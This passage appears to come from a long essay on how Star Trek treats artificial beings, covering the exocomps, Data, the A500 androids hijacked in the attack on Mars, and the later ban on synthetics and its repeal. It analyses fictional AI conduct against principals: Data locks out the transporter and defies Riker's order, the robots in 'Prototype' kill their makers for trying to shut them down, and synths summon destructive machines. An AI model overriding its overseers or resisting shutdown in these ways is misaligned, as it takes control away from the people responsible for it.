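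Data also risks reading every result as a sign of life. He did so when an exocomp ran, and eventually did so again when one stayed put in another trial. He can be defended against the charge of bending the evidence because the unexpected tool was something he could see and had not predicted. But he is relying on one escape and one tool, and the station is in trouble again before he can tell anyone about the tool.

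### Data locks the transporter

The fountain surges while Picard is inspecting it with La Forge, and radiation floods the station. Most of the staff escape. Picard and La Forge stay to look for a missing worker and find him dead. By then the radiation prevents the ship from beaming them out, and a shuttle would arrive too late. A low-yield torpedo could shut the fountain down, but it would take an hour to program. Farallon says she can program the exocomps in about a minute to beam into the particle stream and blow themselves up.

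Data tells Riker, who is in command, what he has learned, and predicts that the exocomps will refuse. Riker will not risk two officers on that belief. Farallon then disconnects the command pathways that let the exocomps act for themselves, which DeCandido calls a lobotomy. The precaution weakens her argument that they are only tools, since its purpose is to stop them from refusing. Data locks out the transporter and does not back down when Riker threatens to court-martial him. Data offers to go to the station himself. Riker says that the radiation would kill even him, and Data answers that he is free to make that choice and the exocomps are not.

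Riker has a serious case, because he knows that Picard and La Forge are people and has only Data's word that the exocomps might be. If only the number of lives mattered, sacrificing three exocomps to save two men would be the better choice unless the chance that an exocomp's life counts as much as a man's were higher than two in three. Data's evidence is not that strong, and Jammer's Reviews objects that he is prepared to let his captain die on a hunch.

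But counting lives leaves out two differences. Picard and La Forge had accepted the dangers of their profession and chosen to stay on the station, while the exocomps had done neither. And Riker would be killing the exocomps to save the men, whereas Data would be failing to save the men. Many people think it is worse to kill than to let die, even when the numbers are the same, and Data's position is hard to understand without some such view.

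The official synopsis, TrekCore's *Episode Synopsis*, says Data refuses because he is unwilling to sacrifice one life to save another. Taken literally, this would be a poor argument, since it forbids any rescue in which someone dies, and he has just offered to make one. It also does not fit his later acceptance of a plan that might still kill all the exocomps, provided that they choose it. His real objection seems to be to sacrificing a being without its consent.

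This also gives him a partial answer to DeCandido's example of the virus, because a virus cannot be consulted. Asking for the exocomps' agreement makes sense only if they can choose; otherwise, Data has delayed the rescue for nothing. So the argument still depends on whether they are sentient, or close to it, which the crew had not established.

### Did the exocomps consent?

Riker breaks the deadlock by suggesting that if the exocomps are alive, as Data claims, they should decide for themselves. Farallon reconnects their pathways and the crew gives them the original instructions. The exocomps immediately change the instructions, and then the transporter coordinates. Farallon thinks Data is crediting them with superior intelligence, but he says only that "they do have superior experience" of the station.

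The exocomps beam across and draw power from the core, which opens a gap in the interference long enough for the *Enterprise* to recover Picard and La Forge. The ship then retrieves two of the exocomps. The third has to stay behind to keep the gap open for the others, and dies there.

Real consent requires understanding what is proposed, being able to refuse, and somehow communicating agreement. The exocomps do well on the first requirement. They knew the station better than the crew did, and they found a plan that achieved the purpose of the order with less loss. They would have had trouble improving on the order without understanding its purpose.

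The exocomps could also refuse. One had already done so on the station by burning out its own command circuits, and Farallon had undone the measure that would have stopped them from doing it again. Their freedom was still limited, because they had only a few minutes to decide and their inventor had built them to solve problems for other people. A commenter on Jammer's Reviews compares them to domestic animals, which may risk their lives for their owners without making what we would call an informed decision. Humans also have motives they did not choose, so the comparison does not prove that the exocomps were unfree, but it does make their willingness less impressive.

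Communication is the weakest part. According to TrekToday, Riker agreed to see whether the exocomps would remain active after receiving the new instructions, and Data was prepared to treat that as a choice to accept the mission. By that standard, an ordinary tool such as a power drill would also be consenting, because it remains active when someone switches it on.

The exocomps rejected the plan they had been given and substituted another with the same aim. This is good evidence that they refused to blow themselves up and fairly good evidence that they were willing to help, but it does not show that each of them agreed to the risk. Nobody knows how the three decided which one would stay, and TrekToday suggests that the sacrifice might reflect a disregard for individuals like that of the Borg, a collective of cyborgs in *The Next Generation*, rather than altruism.

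An early version of the story would have avoided this difficulty, because Riker could have asked one of the machines for its answer. According to TrekCore's *Episode Behind the Scenes*, the first premise, by the writer L.D. Scott, had talking wall terminals and household appliances in place of the exocomps.

The rescue also undermines the evidence Data began with. He first suspected that exocomps were alive because one had saved itself, but at the end one does not save itself. A survival instinct alone would not explain that. Both events would make sense if exocomps could weigh their own survival against other goals, which would take much more than a survival instinct. They would also make sense if exocomps were very capable machines that calculate the best result for a mission and count their own loss as a drawback.

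DeCandido thinks the ending is an evasion, because the exocomps find a solution that spares everyone from facing the conflict. The episode does avoid the hardest outcome. If the exocomps had shut themselves down, Riker would have had to either override a refusal he had invited or let his captain die.

### What changed afterwards

At the end of the episode, Farallon says that she does not know exactly what the exocomps are, and that until she does, "I won't be treating them as simple tools." Retellings make her commitment sound stronger. Lynch says that she agrees not to exploit her creations any longer, and Belt writes that she will study them as intelligent beings. On screen, she commits only herself, and only until she finds out what they are. Her promise would not stop another engineer from copying the design and using the copies as before.

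Data explains to Picard that the exocomps had no one else to speak for them, and that he had to do for them what Picard once did for him. Picard calls it "the most human decision you've ever made". Belt thinks "human" is the wrong word and would have preferred "conscious". Picard's approval is generous, since the decision might have killed him, but it is praise from a friend and establishes nothing about exocomps. It also leaves unclear whether other officers may refuse such an order, because Picard neither endorses nor punishes the disobedience under regulations. Ex Astris Scientia's *The Next Generation (TNG) Season 6 Reviews* jokes that the disobedience may be why Data never gets a promotion, while DeCandido and Jammer's Reviews both think he deserved serious consequences.

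The story contains no hearing and leads to no order or law. Ex Astris Scientia's *Artificial Lifeforms*, a fan analysis, says that "there are no legal proceedings that we know of" for the exocomps. No judge considers whether Louvois's ruling, which gave Data his own freedom, applies to a machine that belongs to an outside scientist. Data never asks for a hearing, and he secures what freedom the exocomps get by locking a transporter.

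The crew might have cited the nanites as a second precedent. These microscopic robots developed a collective intelligence in the earlier episode "Evolution". Ex Astris Scientia's review finds it strange that no one mentions them, since each nanite had only a tiny fraction of an exocomp's circuitry and memory, and the crew had still come to recognise them as a form of life. The omission suggests that recognition in the Federation depends a good deal on who is present and what they remember. An exocomp later joins Starfleet in the animated series *Lower Decks*, but Farallon's promise does not explain how it became eligible.

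### The dispute over the episode

Lynch gave "The Quality of Life" full marks and called it the first really thought-provoking episode of the season. His one reservation was about the accident on the station, since he would have liked the crew to examine the exocomps without an emergency, as they had done with Data and Lal. DeCandido objected to the emergency more strongly, arguing that the script rules out every other rescue merely to create tension, and that Riker and Data could have used the time they spend arguing to send a shuttle. Doux Reviews' *Star Trek The Next Generation* (2018) found the episode entertaining at times but often senseless and unfocused.

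TrekToday's reviewer found the episode offensive, reading it as a disguised argument against abortion in which the words "life" and "choice" keep recurring and the right to choose goes to embryonic lifeforms while two grown men face death. In the reviewer's reading, Data would save a fetus and let its mother die. The reviewer connects this with the treatment of Farallon, the woman who invented the exocomps. She apologises for being touchy, sulks over setbacks and lacks the imagination to appreciate what she has made, while male inventors in the franchise, such as Soong, get to think of themselves as near-gods. The reviewer saw the same pattern in the opening scene, where the crew argue over beards and make-up during a poker game.

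The criticism of Farallon is partly fair, although one commenter on Jammer's Reviews finds her sympathetic and thinks most viewers would share her scepticism. The comparison with abortion is less convincing, because it uses "potential" in two senses. Opponents of abortion often argue that a fetus deserves protection partly because of the person it will become, while Picard and Data are concerned with what the exocomps may already be. The evidence is what the exocomps have done, including refusing an order, and a fetus can do nothing similar. A viewer could agree with Data and hold any opinion about abortion.

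TrekToday is more convincing when it accuses the franchise of inconsistency. In the original series, Captain Kirk talked the M-5 computer into destroying itself after it had fought to survive, and nobody charged him with murder. If fighting to protect oneself makes a machine sentient, the reviewer asks, why did the M-5 not count? Data also fires on enemy ships when he has to. The M-5, unlike the exocomps, had killed people, which would justify stopping it by force but not treating its destruction as morally unimportant.

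The reviewer also proposes a better ending, in which Data beams himself into the radiation. Either the exocomps rescue him, or the crew does and the exocomps' nature stays uncertain. In the episode, Data offers to go only when he knows that Riker must forbid it. The criticism is good because Data had already disobeyed Riker and controlled the transporter, so he could probably have gone without permission.

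Jammer's Reviews gave the episode two and a half stars and objected to the idea that all life has equal value. The reviewer argues that a driver who kills a deer does not feel as bad as one who kills a person, because people's relationships and attachments make some lives more important to them. This describes people's feelings quite accurately, but as a rule for deciding who gets protection, it would have put the exocomps at a disadvantage, since nobody but Data had any reason to care about them. Any new kind of being would have the same problem until it formed relationships.

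Belt's essay is the most sympathetic of the later responses and the only one that compares the exocomps with real AI research at any length. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues published *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, which listed 14 "indicator properties" that would make an AI system a better candidate for consciousness. Belt reduces the list to nine headings, including learning, agency, higher-order thought and emotion, and concludes that the exocomps meet all nine. She says she simplified the categories a good deal and is no expert on global workspace theory or attention schema theory, two of the theories behind the list, neither of which is named in her headings.

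Some of Belt's ticks are easy to justify. The exocomps plainly learn and act on their own decisions, but it is harder to say what on screen reveals an emotion. A larger difficulty is that Butlin, Long and their colleagues took their indicators from scientific theories of how consciousness arises, and most of them concern how a system processes information internally. They chose this approach partly because behaviour can mislead. Recurrent processing, which is on Belt's list, means that signals loop back through a perceptual system instead of passing through it once. A viewer cannot tell from watching an exocomp fix a pipe whether it does that. The new pathways that Farallon dismissed as a malfunction might have told the crew more, but nobody in the story studies what they do.

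Belt also raises the paper's warning about over-attribution, the human tendency to see minds in systems that lack them. She thinks the episode partly avoids this problem because Data, who judges the exocomps, is artificial himself. But she wonders whether she is over-attributing too when she pictures Data recognising an infant version of his own kind.

Long, Butlin and Jonathan Birch, another of the 19 behind the 2023 list, co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which argued that there was a realistic possibility of conscious AI systems in the near future and that companies should begin to assess their systems for consciousness. In 2025 most of the original group, joined by the philosopher David Chalmers and others, published *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, which presents the indicators as evidence that should raise or lower a person's confidence that a given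 system is conscious. By that standard, an exocomp that showed several of the indicators would deserve further study, which is roughly what Picard said before the fountain failed.

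## A synthetic workforce and the attack on Mars

Farallon promised to stop treating her exocomps as simple tools, but the Federation had many other machines. By 2385 Starfleet's shipyards on Mars relied on androids with pale skin and yellow eyes like Data's. On 5 April that year, some of the androids helped destroy the shipyards, and more than 92,000 people died.

### Torres on the Federation's robots

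"Prototype", an episode of *Voyager* that aired on 15 January 1996, takes place in 2372, three years after Farallon's promise. Torres, the ship's chief engineer, revives a robot that the crew has found drifting in space. The robot, Automated Personnel Unit 3947, abducts her to make her build a prototype for its people, who are wearing out and cannot make more of themselves. While she works, 3947 asks whether her own culture has artificial lifeforms and whether they are servants. She hesitates, then says that one could call the Federation's robots servants, but that they are not sentient, except for Data, whom people treat like any human. 3947 says it would like to meet him, because he has the same standing as a "Builder", its word for the people who made it.

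Torres's answer is valuable because few characters describe the position of artificial beings in the Federation as a whole, but she is not an ideal witness. She is a prisoner talking to her captor, and she never finished Starfleet Academy. She leaves out the exocomps and the Doctor, *Voyager*'s holographic physician, although she had asked him earlier in the episode for advice on saving 3947. Memory Alpha's *Prototype (episode)* suggests that she may mean the only artificial being whom Starfleet at large recognises. TrekToday observes that she knows Data's legal status but seems unaware of the controversy over Lal.

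Her captain, Kathryn Janeway, takes a more generous view of 3947's people. Soon after meeting one of them, she accepts that they have the same rights as organic lifeforms, though she still forbids Torres to help them reproduce because the Prime Directive rules out that kind of interference. Torres, meanwhile, calls the Federation's own robots servants. Both women can be right if those robots really have no minds, but neither mentions anyone having checked whether they do.

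The robot 3947 eventually explains what happened to the Builders. Two peoples had built robots to fight each other, then made peace and tried to switch the robots off. The robots on both sides decided their makers had become the enemy and killed them. Torres, horrified, stabs the prototype she has just brought to life. Thirteen years later in the story, many people in the Federation wrongly believe their own androids have turned on them in much the same way.

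### Ensign Peanut Hamper

"No Small Parts" (2020), an episode of the animated comedy *Lower Decks* set in 2380, introduces Ensign Peanut Hamper, an exocomp and new officer on the starship *Cerritos*. Unlike the exocomps of 2369, she can talk, and she has chosen a name that she calculates to be mathematically perfect. When an enemy ship is tearing the *Cerritos* apart, her crewmates ask her to beam across with a computer virus. She refuses, tells them she joined Starfleet only to annoy her father, and beams herself to safety. The ship's security chief dies carrying out the mission.

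The joke reverses "The Quality of Life", in which Data had to guess what three silent exocomps wanted from the fact that they stayed switched on. Peanut Hamper says no, and nobody disconnects her command pathways or sends her anyway. This is good evidence that at least one exocomp had an officer's standing by 2380, but poor evidence about exocomps in general, because Starfleet had also commissioned Data, and his commission did nothing for Lal.

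A 2022 episode ends with Peanut Hamper locked up at the Daystrom Institute next to AGIMUS, a computer with ambitions to rule. Reactor's review of a later episode of *Picard* complains that the institute's storage station ought to contain "fun things" such as AGIMUS, Peanut Hamper or the Ark of the Covenant. The remark is only an aside, but it lists a former ensign among stored objects, a joke the series had invited by holding her there.

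### The A500s

Bruce Maddox eventually got his android workforce. Many scientists had failed to repeat Soong's work, and according to Memory Alpha, doing so on a large scale became possible only after Data's death, which the film *Star Trek: Nemesis* places in 2379. The Daystrom Institute's Division of Advanced Synthetic Research, where Maddox worked, then produced an android labourer called the A500. Louvois's ruling did not prevent this, because she had let Data refuse to be taken apart but had not forbidden anyone to build androids by other means.

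The A500s worked at the Utopia Planitia Fleet Yards on Mars, Starfleet's main shipyard. In 2385 the yards were assembling a fleet to evacuate the Romulans, old rivals of the Federation whose sun was about to explode. Living technicians worked beside the androids, and each outlying station had supervisors for "Synthetic Personnel". According to *A500*, a BreezeWiki mirror of a Memory Alpha page, the androids could speak, follow spoken instructions and tear titanium apart with their bare hands, but they did not understand humour. They probably all had the same male face, with a letter and a number on the forehead to tell them apart. Off duty, they were stored twelve to a compartment.

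Viewers first saw the androids at work in "Maps and Legends", the second episode of *Picard*, which aired on 30 January 2020. A worker named Pincus opens a storage compartment and says, "Good morning, plastic people." The androids greet him and walk out with him. In the workroom, a colleague asks an android named F8 whether he was out partying the night before. Trek Report's *PICARD* records his answer as "Hell yeah."

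Reviewers interpreted this banter very differently. MetaWitches' recap of the episode (2020) noted Pincus's big smile and a crew that mostly tolerates F8 and defends him against one hostile colleague. Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek (2020), a fan blog, called the insult "plastic faces" a "chillingly racist taunt". TrekNews's 2020 review considered the scene a great illustration of how poorly humans treated synthetics. Some crew members treat F8 better than others, but his position is the same whoever is on shift. The humans grumble about having to work on First Contact Day, the holiday marking humanity's first meeting with aliens, but nobody suggests that F8 might want the day off.

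The A500s have the same human shape as Data and much the same colouring. La Forge once guessed that Soong gave Data that shape so that humans could relate to him more easily, but Memory Alpha reports that the A500s made some people uneasy. In *Recap*, on the official *Star Trek* site, Krishna wonders whether the resemblance to Data was deliberate or whether nobody cared enough to give labourers a better complexion.

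### The morning of 5 April 2385

Only a skeleton crew is on duty because of the holiday. The humans collect lunch from the replicator and complain about it. F8 stands still, as if switched off. Then his eyes light up, his irises move strangely, and he starts working very fast through a wall of control panels behind the replicator. The alarms sound while his colleagues are still joking that he is lucky not to have to eat the food. The planet's deflector shields are down, and a computer voice announces that "multiple synthetic units have been compromised".

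When the crew try to stop F8, he shoots them with a cutting tool. TrekCore noticed that he also kills two Starfleet security officers. Mars's defense satellites fire on the planet's surface, and ships controlled by synthetics attack the shipyards and the rescue fleet. Once nobody is left to interfere, F8 shoots himself in the head. According to Memory Delta, a fan wiki, Starfleet sent ships at high speed but they arrived too late. The bombardment set fire to gases in the Martian atmosphere, which were still burning in 2399.

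"Children of Mars", a short companion episode released in January 2020, shows news of the attack reaching a school. One pupil's mother is a rigger at the yards. Memory Delta puts the first reported death toll at more than three thousand and the final one at 92,143.

The attack also destroyed the evacuation fleet. In *Picard*, the retired Jean-Luc Picard speaks of ten thousand ferries, while Memory Alpha's chronology for 2385 has twenty thousand ships under construction. Around nine hundred million Romulans lived in the path of the supernova. Picard, who was leading the evacuation, proposed replacing the lost ships with old ones from storage, but Starfleet called off the rescue. Fourteen member species had already weakened the plan by threatening to leave the Federation if it kept helping the Romulans. Picard offered his resignation as a last threat, and Starfleet accepted it. Silliman, in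 *Inner pain leads to the best quotes from Star Trek*, quotes his complaint from that day: "nobody is thinking, nobody is listening. They're just reacting."

In "Ouroboros, Part II", a 2024 episode of the animated series *Star Trek: Prodigy*, Admiral Jellico defends a decision to stop exploring and concentrate on protecting Federation citizens. His reasons include a shortage of engineers and the loss of the A500s. Starfleet's commanders considered these androids essential three years after the first of them went to work, if the licensed account of their origin is right.

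### What the investigators concluded

The official inquiry blamed a fatal code error in the A500's operating system, but Gizmodo's description of the attack suggests that the public saw it as terrorism by rogue synthetic workers. According to Memory Delta, however, the Federation Council imposed the ban on synthetic life because nobody could establish how or why the androids had gone wrong.

If a code error caused the attack, the A500s were defective equipment, but if they committed terrorism, they must have had a motive and therefore minds. Although the Federation never said that the A500s had minds, it banned all synthetic life, as though future androids might have them. The ban makes more sense as a response to a revolt than to a bug in one model's software.

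The computer voice on Mars came closer to the truth than the inquiry did when it said "compromised", a security term for a system that an intruder has got into. Viewers in 2020 also had F8's eyes as a clue, and several immediately guessed that an intruder was responsible. MetaWitches thought that someone had taken control of the synths and asked what the synths themselves could have gained from the attack. Trek Report listed suspects including the Romulans, sentient androids and a faction within Starfleet opposed to the rescue. Krishna suggested that F8 had been instructed to destroy himself so that nobody could analyse his remains.

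### Commodore Oh and the vision

Romulans were behind the attack on Mars. In "Maps and Legends" Picard's housekeeper Laris, a former agent of the Romulan secret police, tells him about the Zhat Vash, a much older organisation that uses the police as cover. Its members hate and fear artificial life, which she says is why Romulans have no androids or cybernetics and use computers only for calculation. The Zhat Vash guard a secret so terrible that learning it can break a person's mind.

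"Broken Pieces", which aired on 12 March 2020, gives the rest of the explanation. Long ago, the Romulans found a message on the planet Aia. The people of Aia had built artificial lifeforms, which turned on them and, Memory Alpha presumes, wiped them out. Recruits to the Zhat Vash experience the message as a vision of destruction, and some do not survive. Oh, who is half Romulan, had seen this vision. She passed as a Vulcan, joined Starfleet, became its head of security, and arranged the attack on Mars. The review site Trekking with Dennis guesses that she had led earlier recruits through the same ritual, which is a reasonable inference from how she conducts the one on screen.

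The Zhat Vash mistook the vision for a warning to organic beings like themselves. In the season's closing episodes, an android named Sutra sees it and realises that its makers left it for other synthetics. It contains instructions for calling a far more powerful synthetic civilisation from beyond the galaxy to come and free them. The danger to organic life was real, since these rescuers were willing to destroy it. But Sutra's community decides to call them only because a Romulan fleet is on its way to kill everyone there.

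Memory Alpha describes a Federation without synthetic life as the original goal of the Zhat Vash. They had no particular quarrel with the labourers on Mars, but staged the attack so that the Federation would choose to ban synthetic life itself. The ban lasted fourteen years. The attack also destroyed the ships that would have carried Romulans to safety, so the Zhat Vash helped to condemn millions of their own people to prevent a catastrophe they had seen in a vision.

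The attack is therefore not evidence that the A500s resented their treatment. Den of Geek finds it hard not to sympathise when mistreated androids go on a killing spree, but F8 was not rebelling or taking revenge for being kept in a cupboard. Oh made him kill his colleagues and then himself. If he had a mind, he was one of her victims, and otherwise she used him as a weapon.

### Had Picard accepted what he once condemned?

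Guinan had warned Picard about an army of disposable androids, and he won Data's case by repeating her warning in court. Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek writes that by 2385 their grim prediction had come true. TrekCore writes that Pincus's phrase "plastic people" echoes her "disposable people".

Giant Freakin Robot's *Picard Ruins Star Trek's Most Powerful Moment* accuses Picard of hypocrisy "in the first degree" because he opposes the ban that follows the attack but had no objection to the android workforce that came before it. The article wrongly describes him relaxing at his vineyard while androids did the work, when he retired there only after the attack. Correcting this doesn't help him much, because while the A500s were working, he was the admiral in charge of the rescue and they were helping to build his fleet.

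*Picard* never shows Picard approving of the A500s or protesting against them, so the charge depends on what an admiral in his position must have known. He could hardly have missed them. Picard could answer that he faced an emergency with nine hundred million lives at stake. But Maddox could have given a similar reason at Data's hearing in 2365, when he wanted androids to take on dangerous work and spare human lives, and Picard did not accept it then. Picard could also answer that the A500s were not people, which is a much better answer if it is true.

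A Den of Geek article focuses more on how the Federation gets its unpleasant jobs done than on Picard. Federation citizens do only the work they find rewarding, so machines must do jobs like cleaning toilets. But the writer argues that many such jobs, in hospitality or care for example, need a worker who can solve problems and deal with people. A machine able to do all that would be hard to tell from a person. On this view, the Federation could have ended up with slaves without anyone wanting them, by repeatedly asking its engineers for more capable machines.

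The article's best example for accusing the Federation of using sentient workers is the last scene of "Author, Author", not the A500s on Mars. After the tribunal has given the Doctor rights in his novel, the scene moves to a Federation mine on an asteroid, where holograms of his own type dig with pickaxes and secretly pass his book to one another. They have the same origin as the Doctor, whose crew accepts him as a colleague, and they evidently want to read about how he was treated.

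### Were the A500s sentient?

Krishna calls the A500s "clearly non-sentient models made to be workhorses". "Clearly" is too strong for a scene that lasts only a few minutes, but the scene does contain evidence for her view. F8 takes orders, answers when spoken to and misses the joke. Memory Alpha reports that the A500s could not interact with people in any meaningful way. No character, not even Picard, claims that they had inner lives. No A500 on screen refuses an order or does anything unasked, whereas an exocomp burned out its own command circuits to avoid an explosion.

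Some of this would count against Data as well. He was still baffled by humour in 2371, six years after Louvois ruled for him, and many people found him awkward company. F8's "Hell yeah" may be a stock phrase, or it may be a clumsy attempt to join in, like several of Data's. The A500s speak, reason and handle complicated machinery, so they could have some claim to intelligence, the first part of Maddox's test. There is no evidence in the scene for or against self-awareness or consciousness. F8's behaviour during the attack doesn't settle the question, because somebody else was directing him by then.

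The exocomps are a warning here, because their own inventor, Farallon, mistook the best evidence that they had minds for a malfunction. Picard had wanted them tested merely because they might be alive. By 2385 there were far better reasons to test the A500s, which came out of decades of effort to copy Data, but *Picard* never shows anyone testing them. The evidence on screen is too thin to conclude that the Federation practiced slavery on Mars. If Picard thought these androids were not like Data, he may have been right, but he seems to have accepted this on less proof than he had demanded from Farallon.

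### Versions in licensed fiction

Licensed novels and games answer several of these questions more firmly, but none of what follows is canon. Una McCormack's novel *The Last Best Hope* (2020) covers the years before the attack. According to BreezeWiki's summary, La Forge asks for a labour force to mass-produce evacuation ships. Maddox supplies the cybernetics, and a colleague, Estella Mackenzie, contributes her work on bio-neural circuitry. The first A500s start up in late 2382, and the androids are in mass production by 2383. The novel states outright that they are not sentient. That would clear Picard of accepting slaves, although the project still begins with a request from La Forge, Data's closest friend.

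In an older game manual, the Federation settles the rights of artificial life by law. Memory Beta, a wiki for licensed works, describes a Declaration of Rights of Artificial Life Forms, an amendment to the Federation's founding articles prompted by the discovery of Data. The declaration grants full rights to any being, organic or artificial, but only case by case, once somebody has proved that the being is sentient. It would not have helped F8 unless someone had brought his case, and Data could not have met its standard of proof. Louvois let him go free because nobody could settle whether he was sentient.

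The Federation Council debates B-4's fate in DeCandido's *Articles of the Federation*. On screen he ends up in pieces, and Memory Delta lists him among the androids dismantled after the attack on Mars. In another licensed story, Lal survives and the Federation gets an army of androids as a result. This is close to what Shapiro thought Picard feared when Haftel came to collect Lal, whom everyone had agreed was sentient.

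## The repeal and the status of artificial beings afterwards

After the attack on Mars, the Federation banned the creation of synthetic beings, dismantled its working androids and ended research on them. Bruce Maddox continued his work in secret. By 2399 a settlement of synths is living on a remote planet, and a Romulan fleet is on its way to kill them. The first season of *Picard* ends with the two-part episode "Et in Arcadia Ego", which aired on 19 and 26 March 2020. The synths decide how to defend themselves, and by the last scene the Federation has lifted the ban.

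### The settlement on Coppelius

Maddox worked in secret with Altan Inigo Soong, the son of the man who built Data. Most of their synths have Data's golden skin and yellow eyes, but the twins Dahj and Soji Asha have bodies of flesh and blood. According to Ex Astris Scientia, even a medical scan cannot distinguish them from humans. Maddox sent the twins away to find out why the Federation had really banned synths, and neither knew that she was artificial. Romulan agents killed Dahj. Soji worked as an anthropologist on a captured Borg ship. Rosen (2021) describes how she helped people freed from the Borg recall their earlier identities without knowing that her own was fabricated.

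Picard finds Soji and travels with her to the settlement, Coppelius Station, where she warns the others that 218 Romulan warships are coming. She suggests that everyone leave on *La Sirena*, the ship that brought Picard, although it has no power. Picard promises to speak for the synths and persuade the Federation to lift the ban and defend them. DeCandido (2020), in *I noticed a little turbulence*, describes how Soong ruins the speech by reminding everyone that Picard is on poor terms with the Federation and could not even get it to rescue the Romulans. Soong's objection is reasonable, since Picard cannot yet reach Starfleet and is offering the synths the goodwill of a government that has outlawed them.

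Sutra, a synth who looks exactly like Soji except for her golden skin, proposes answering the ancient message that frightened the Zhat Vash. This would summon the machines that left it, which promise to destroy any organic beings threatening synths. The others hesitate until Narek, a Romulan spy, escapes from custody and a synth named Saga dies. Sutra had arranged the escape. In her official recap, Krishna suspects that Sutra may have attacked Saga herself, and Trek Report's *Et in Arcadia Ego, Part 2* says that Saga's stored memories show Sutra and Narek killing her together. The other synths know none of this when they start building the beacon.

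Soong watches Saga's memories, confronts Sutra and switches her off with a handheld device. Trekking with Dennis' *Et in Arcadia Ego* asks why he does not show the recording to the other synths. It is a good question, because they chose the beacon on false evidence that he could have corrected.

### Starfleet arrives and Soji closes the beacon

Picard spends much of this time under house arrest. Soji tells him that organic beings always decide whether synths live or die, and that calling the machines is the only option left. He replies that saying she has no choice is "a failure of imagination", and begs her not to become the monster the Romulans fear. Agnes Jurati, a cyberneticist who came with him, then breaks him out. He flies *La Sirena* against the Romulan fleet, hoping to delay it and to show the synths that an organic being will risk death for them.

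On the way, Picard tells Jurati that the synths are still children, and that their only teachers have been a couple of hermits and the fear of extermination. He adds that being alive is a responsibility as well as a right. In Lal's case he had spoken only of liberties that Starfleet must respect. The new emphasis makes sense when the synths are about to summon an army, but calling them children is awkward because it excuses them for building the beacon but could also justify letting someone else decide for them. In practice, Picard avoids this difficulty by trying to persuade Soji.

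Still unpersuaded, she catches a grenade that Picard's friends throw at the beacon, finishes her work and opens a portal in space. Riker then arrives with a Starfleet fleet and tells Commodore Oh, who commands the Romulans, that the planet is under Federation protection. Oh answers that the Romulans have the prior claim. Riker has a personal reason to care about the synths, because his son died after the ban made the treatment the boy needed unavailable.

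The protection depends on a message that Picard had managed to send after all. As DeCandido explains in his Reactor review of the finale, Picard reported Coppelius to Starfleet as a first contact and asked for diplomatic protection for its people. First contact is the procedure for meeting an unknown civilisation. The description was generous, since Coppelius was an illegal project by a Federation scientist, but it let Starfleet defend the synths as a foreign people without deciding what rights they would have on Earth.

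When Picard tells Soji that the Romulans will have to answer to the Federation, she points out that the Federation banned synths. He answers that the Federation could have joined the attack if it wanted them dead. He says he saved the synths' lives so that they could save everyone else's in return. Metal tentacles are already coming through the portal when Soji smashes the console and closes it. The Romulans withdraw.

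Picard's willingness to die seems to move her, but she refuses to stop until warships also stand between her people and Oh. She has never been eager to kill. Krishna read her as looking for a less bloody way out that would not sacrifice her own people, and Starfleet's arrival gave her one.

### What the ending disproved

The public had believed that the synths on Mars turned on their makers on their own, but Oh had made them do it. According to Memory Alpha, the Federation repealed the ban thanks to Picard, who proved that an outside force had hijacked the androids. The writers probably meant this, but it is an inference, because no scene shows Picard presenting the proof or anyone in the government accepting it.

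The ending strengthened the broader fear that some synths might one day attack organic life. Sutra helped kill one of her own people for propaganda, and the community agreed to call in machines that it expected to commit mass murder. Trekking with Dennis concludes that the Zhat Vash "were, in a sense, right". The commenter Christopher L. Bennett replies to DeCandido that only Sutra is evil, not the synths as a whole, and that the message may have warped her mind as it had warped that of Jurati, whom Oh had forced to see it. This would explain Sutra's zeal, but most of the others agreed to her plan without seeing the message.

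There are two reasons not to treat Coppelius as a vindication of the Zhat Vash. First, Trekking with Dennis also complains that viewers never learn what the machines would have done, or whether they meant to exterminate organic life everywhere or only around Coppelius. The second and more important reason is that the synths built the beacon because a fleet was coming to exterminate them, so the Zhat Vash had given them a strong motive to become the mortal danger it had predicted.

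Even a correct prediction about some synths would not justify a ban on all of them. Oh ordered her fleet to sterilise a planet on the same day, and nobody treated that as a reason to outlaw all Romulans. The risk is a better argument against making new synths than against those who already exist. A government can reasonably refuse to let a laboratory create a dangerous kind of being, much as it controls other dangerous research. Under its ban, however, the Federation had both dismantled existing androids and stopped anyone from making more, and nobody in the finale separates the two.

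### One line about the repeal

Viewers learn of the repeal on the bridge of *La Sirena*, when Soji says that she is free to travel now that "they've lifted the ban on synthetics". Picard, who by then also has a synthetic body, answers, "Me too!"

DeCandido finds it unsatisfying that a ban that had been part of the series from the beginning ends with "one off-hand line of dialogue". He accepts that Oh's exposure would help, but thinks a lot more had to happen first. Gizmodo Australia asks how the Federation overturned the ban so quickly, and whether it is now "just magically OK again". Both are right, because the ban had stood for fourteen years, and viewers had reason to expect some account of how Federation leaders changed their minds. Without one, viewers can't tell whether the Federation repealed the ban because the synths on Mars were innocent, because synths have rights, or because the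 ban had become embarrassing. Only a repeal based on rights would protect synths if one did commit an atrocity.

Michael Chabon, who ran the first season, says in TrekToday's *Chabon Answers Fan Questions About Star Trek* that enough time passed before the last scene for people to tie up loose ends and for Jurati to hire a lawyer. She needed one because she had killed Maddox after Oh forced the terrifying vision into her mind. Chabon also says that the writers meant Narek, the Romulan who helped to kill Saga, to go into Federation custody, but that this was lost in editing. These details aren't canon, since they happened off screen, but they contrast with the treatment of the synth who plotted with Narek. Soong simply switches her off, and the Daily Dot remarked on how conveniently he does it.

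When Chabon and his fellow producer Akiva Goldsman explained the ending in interviews, they talked mainly about Picard's death and return. In remarks collected by TrekCore, Chabon said that the season's argument all along was that synthetic lifeforms are real and have a right to exist, and that Picard would give his life for that claim. The writers therefore decided that "he needs to prove it with his life". Goldsman told Paste magazine that each *Star Trek* story needs an "other", and that this year it was the synths. Making Picard one of them was meant to test the audience's empathy with the question "Do you feel differently about him?"

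Picard is the easiest synth to accept because viewers had known him for more than thirty years and his new body looks and ages like the old one. A labourer like F8, who kept missing the jokes, would be much harder to accept. Picard's death for the synths proves that he was sincere, but it doesn't prove that they have rights.

### Picard's body and Data's request

Picard dies of a brain disease shortly after the Romulans leave, and Soong, Jurati and Soji move his mind into an artificial body that Soong had prepared for himself. The new body has neither the disease nor any special powers, and it gives him roughly as many years as he would have had without the disease. Chabon says that the body was "organically cultured and grown". Ex Astris Scientia describes it as more like a clone than an android, except that a clone would have to grow up, and describes Picard as both biological and artificial.

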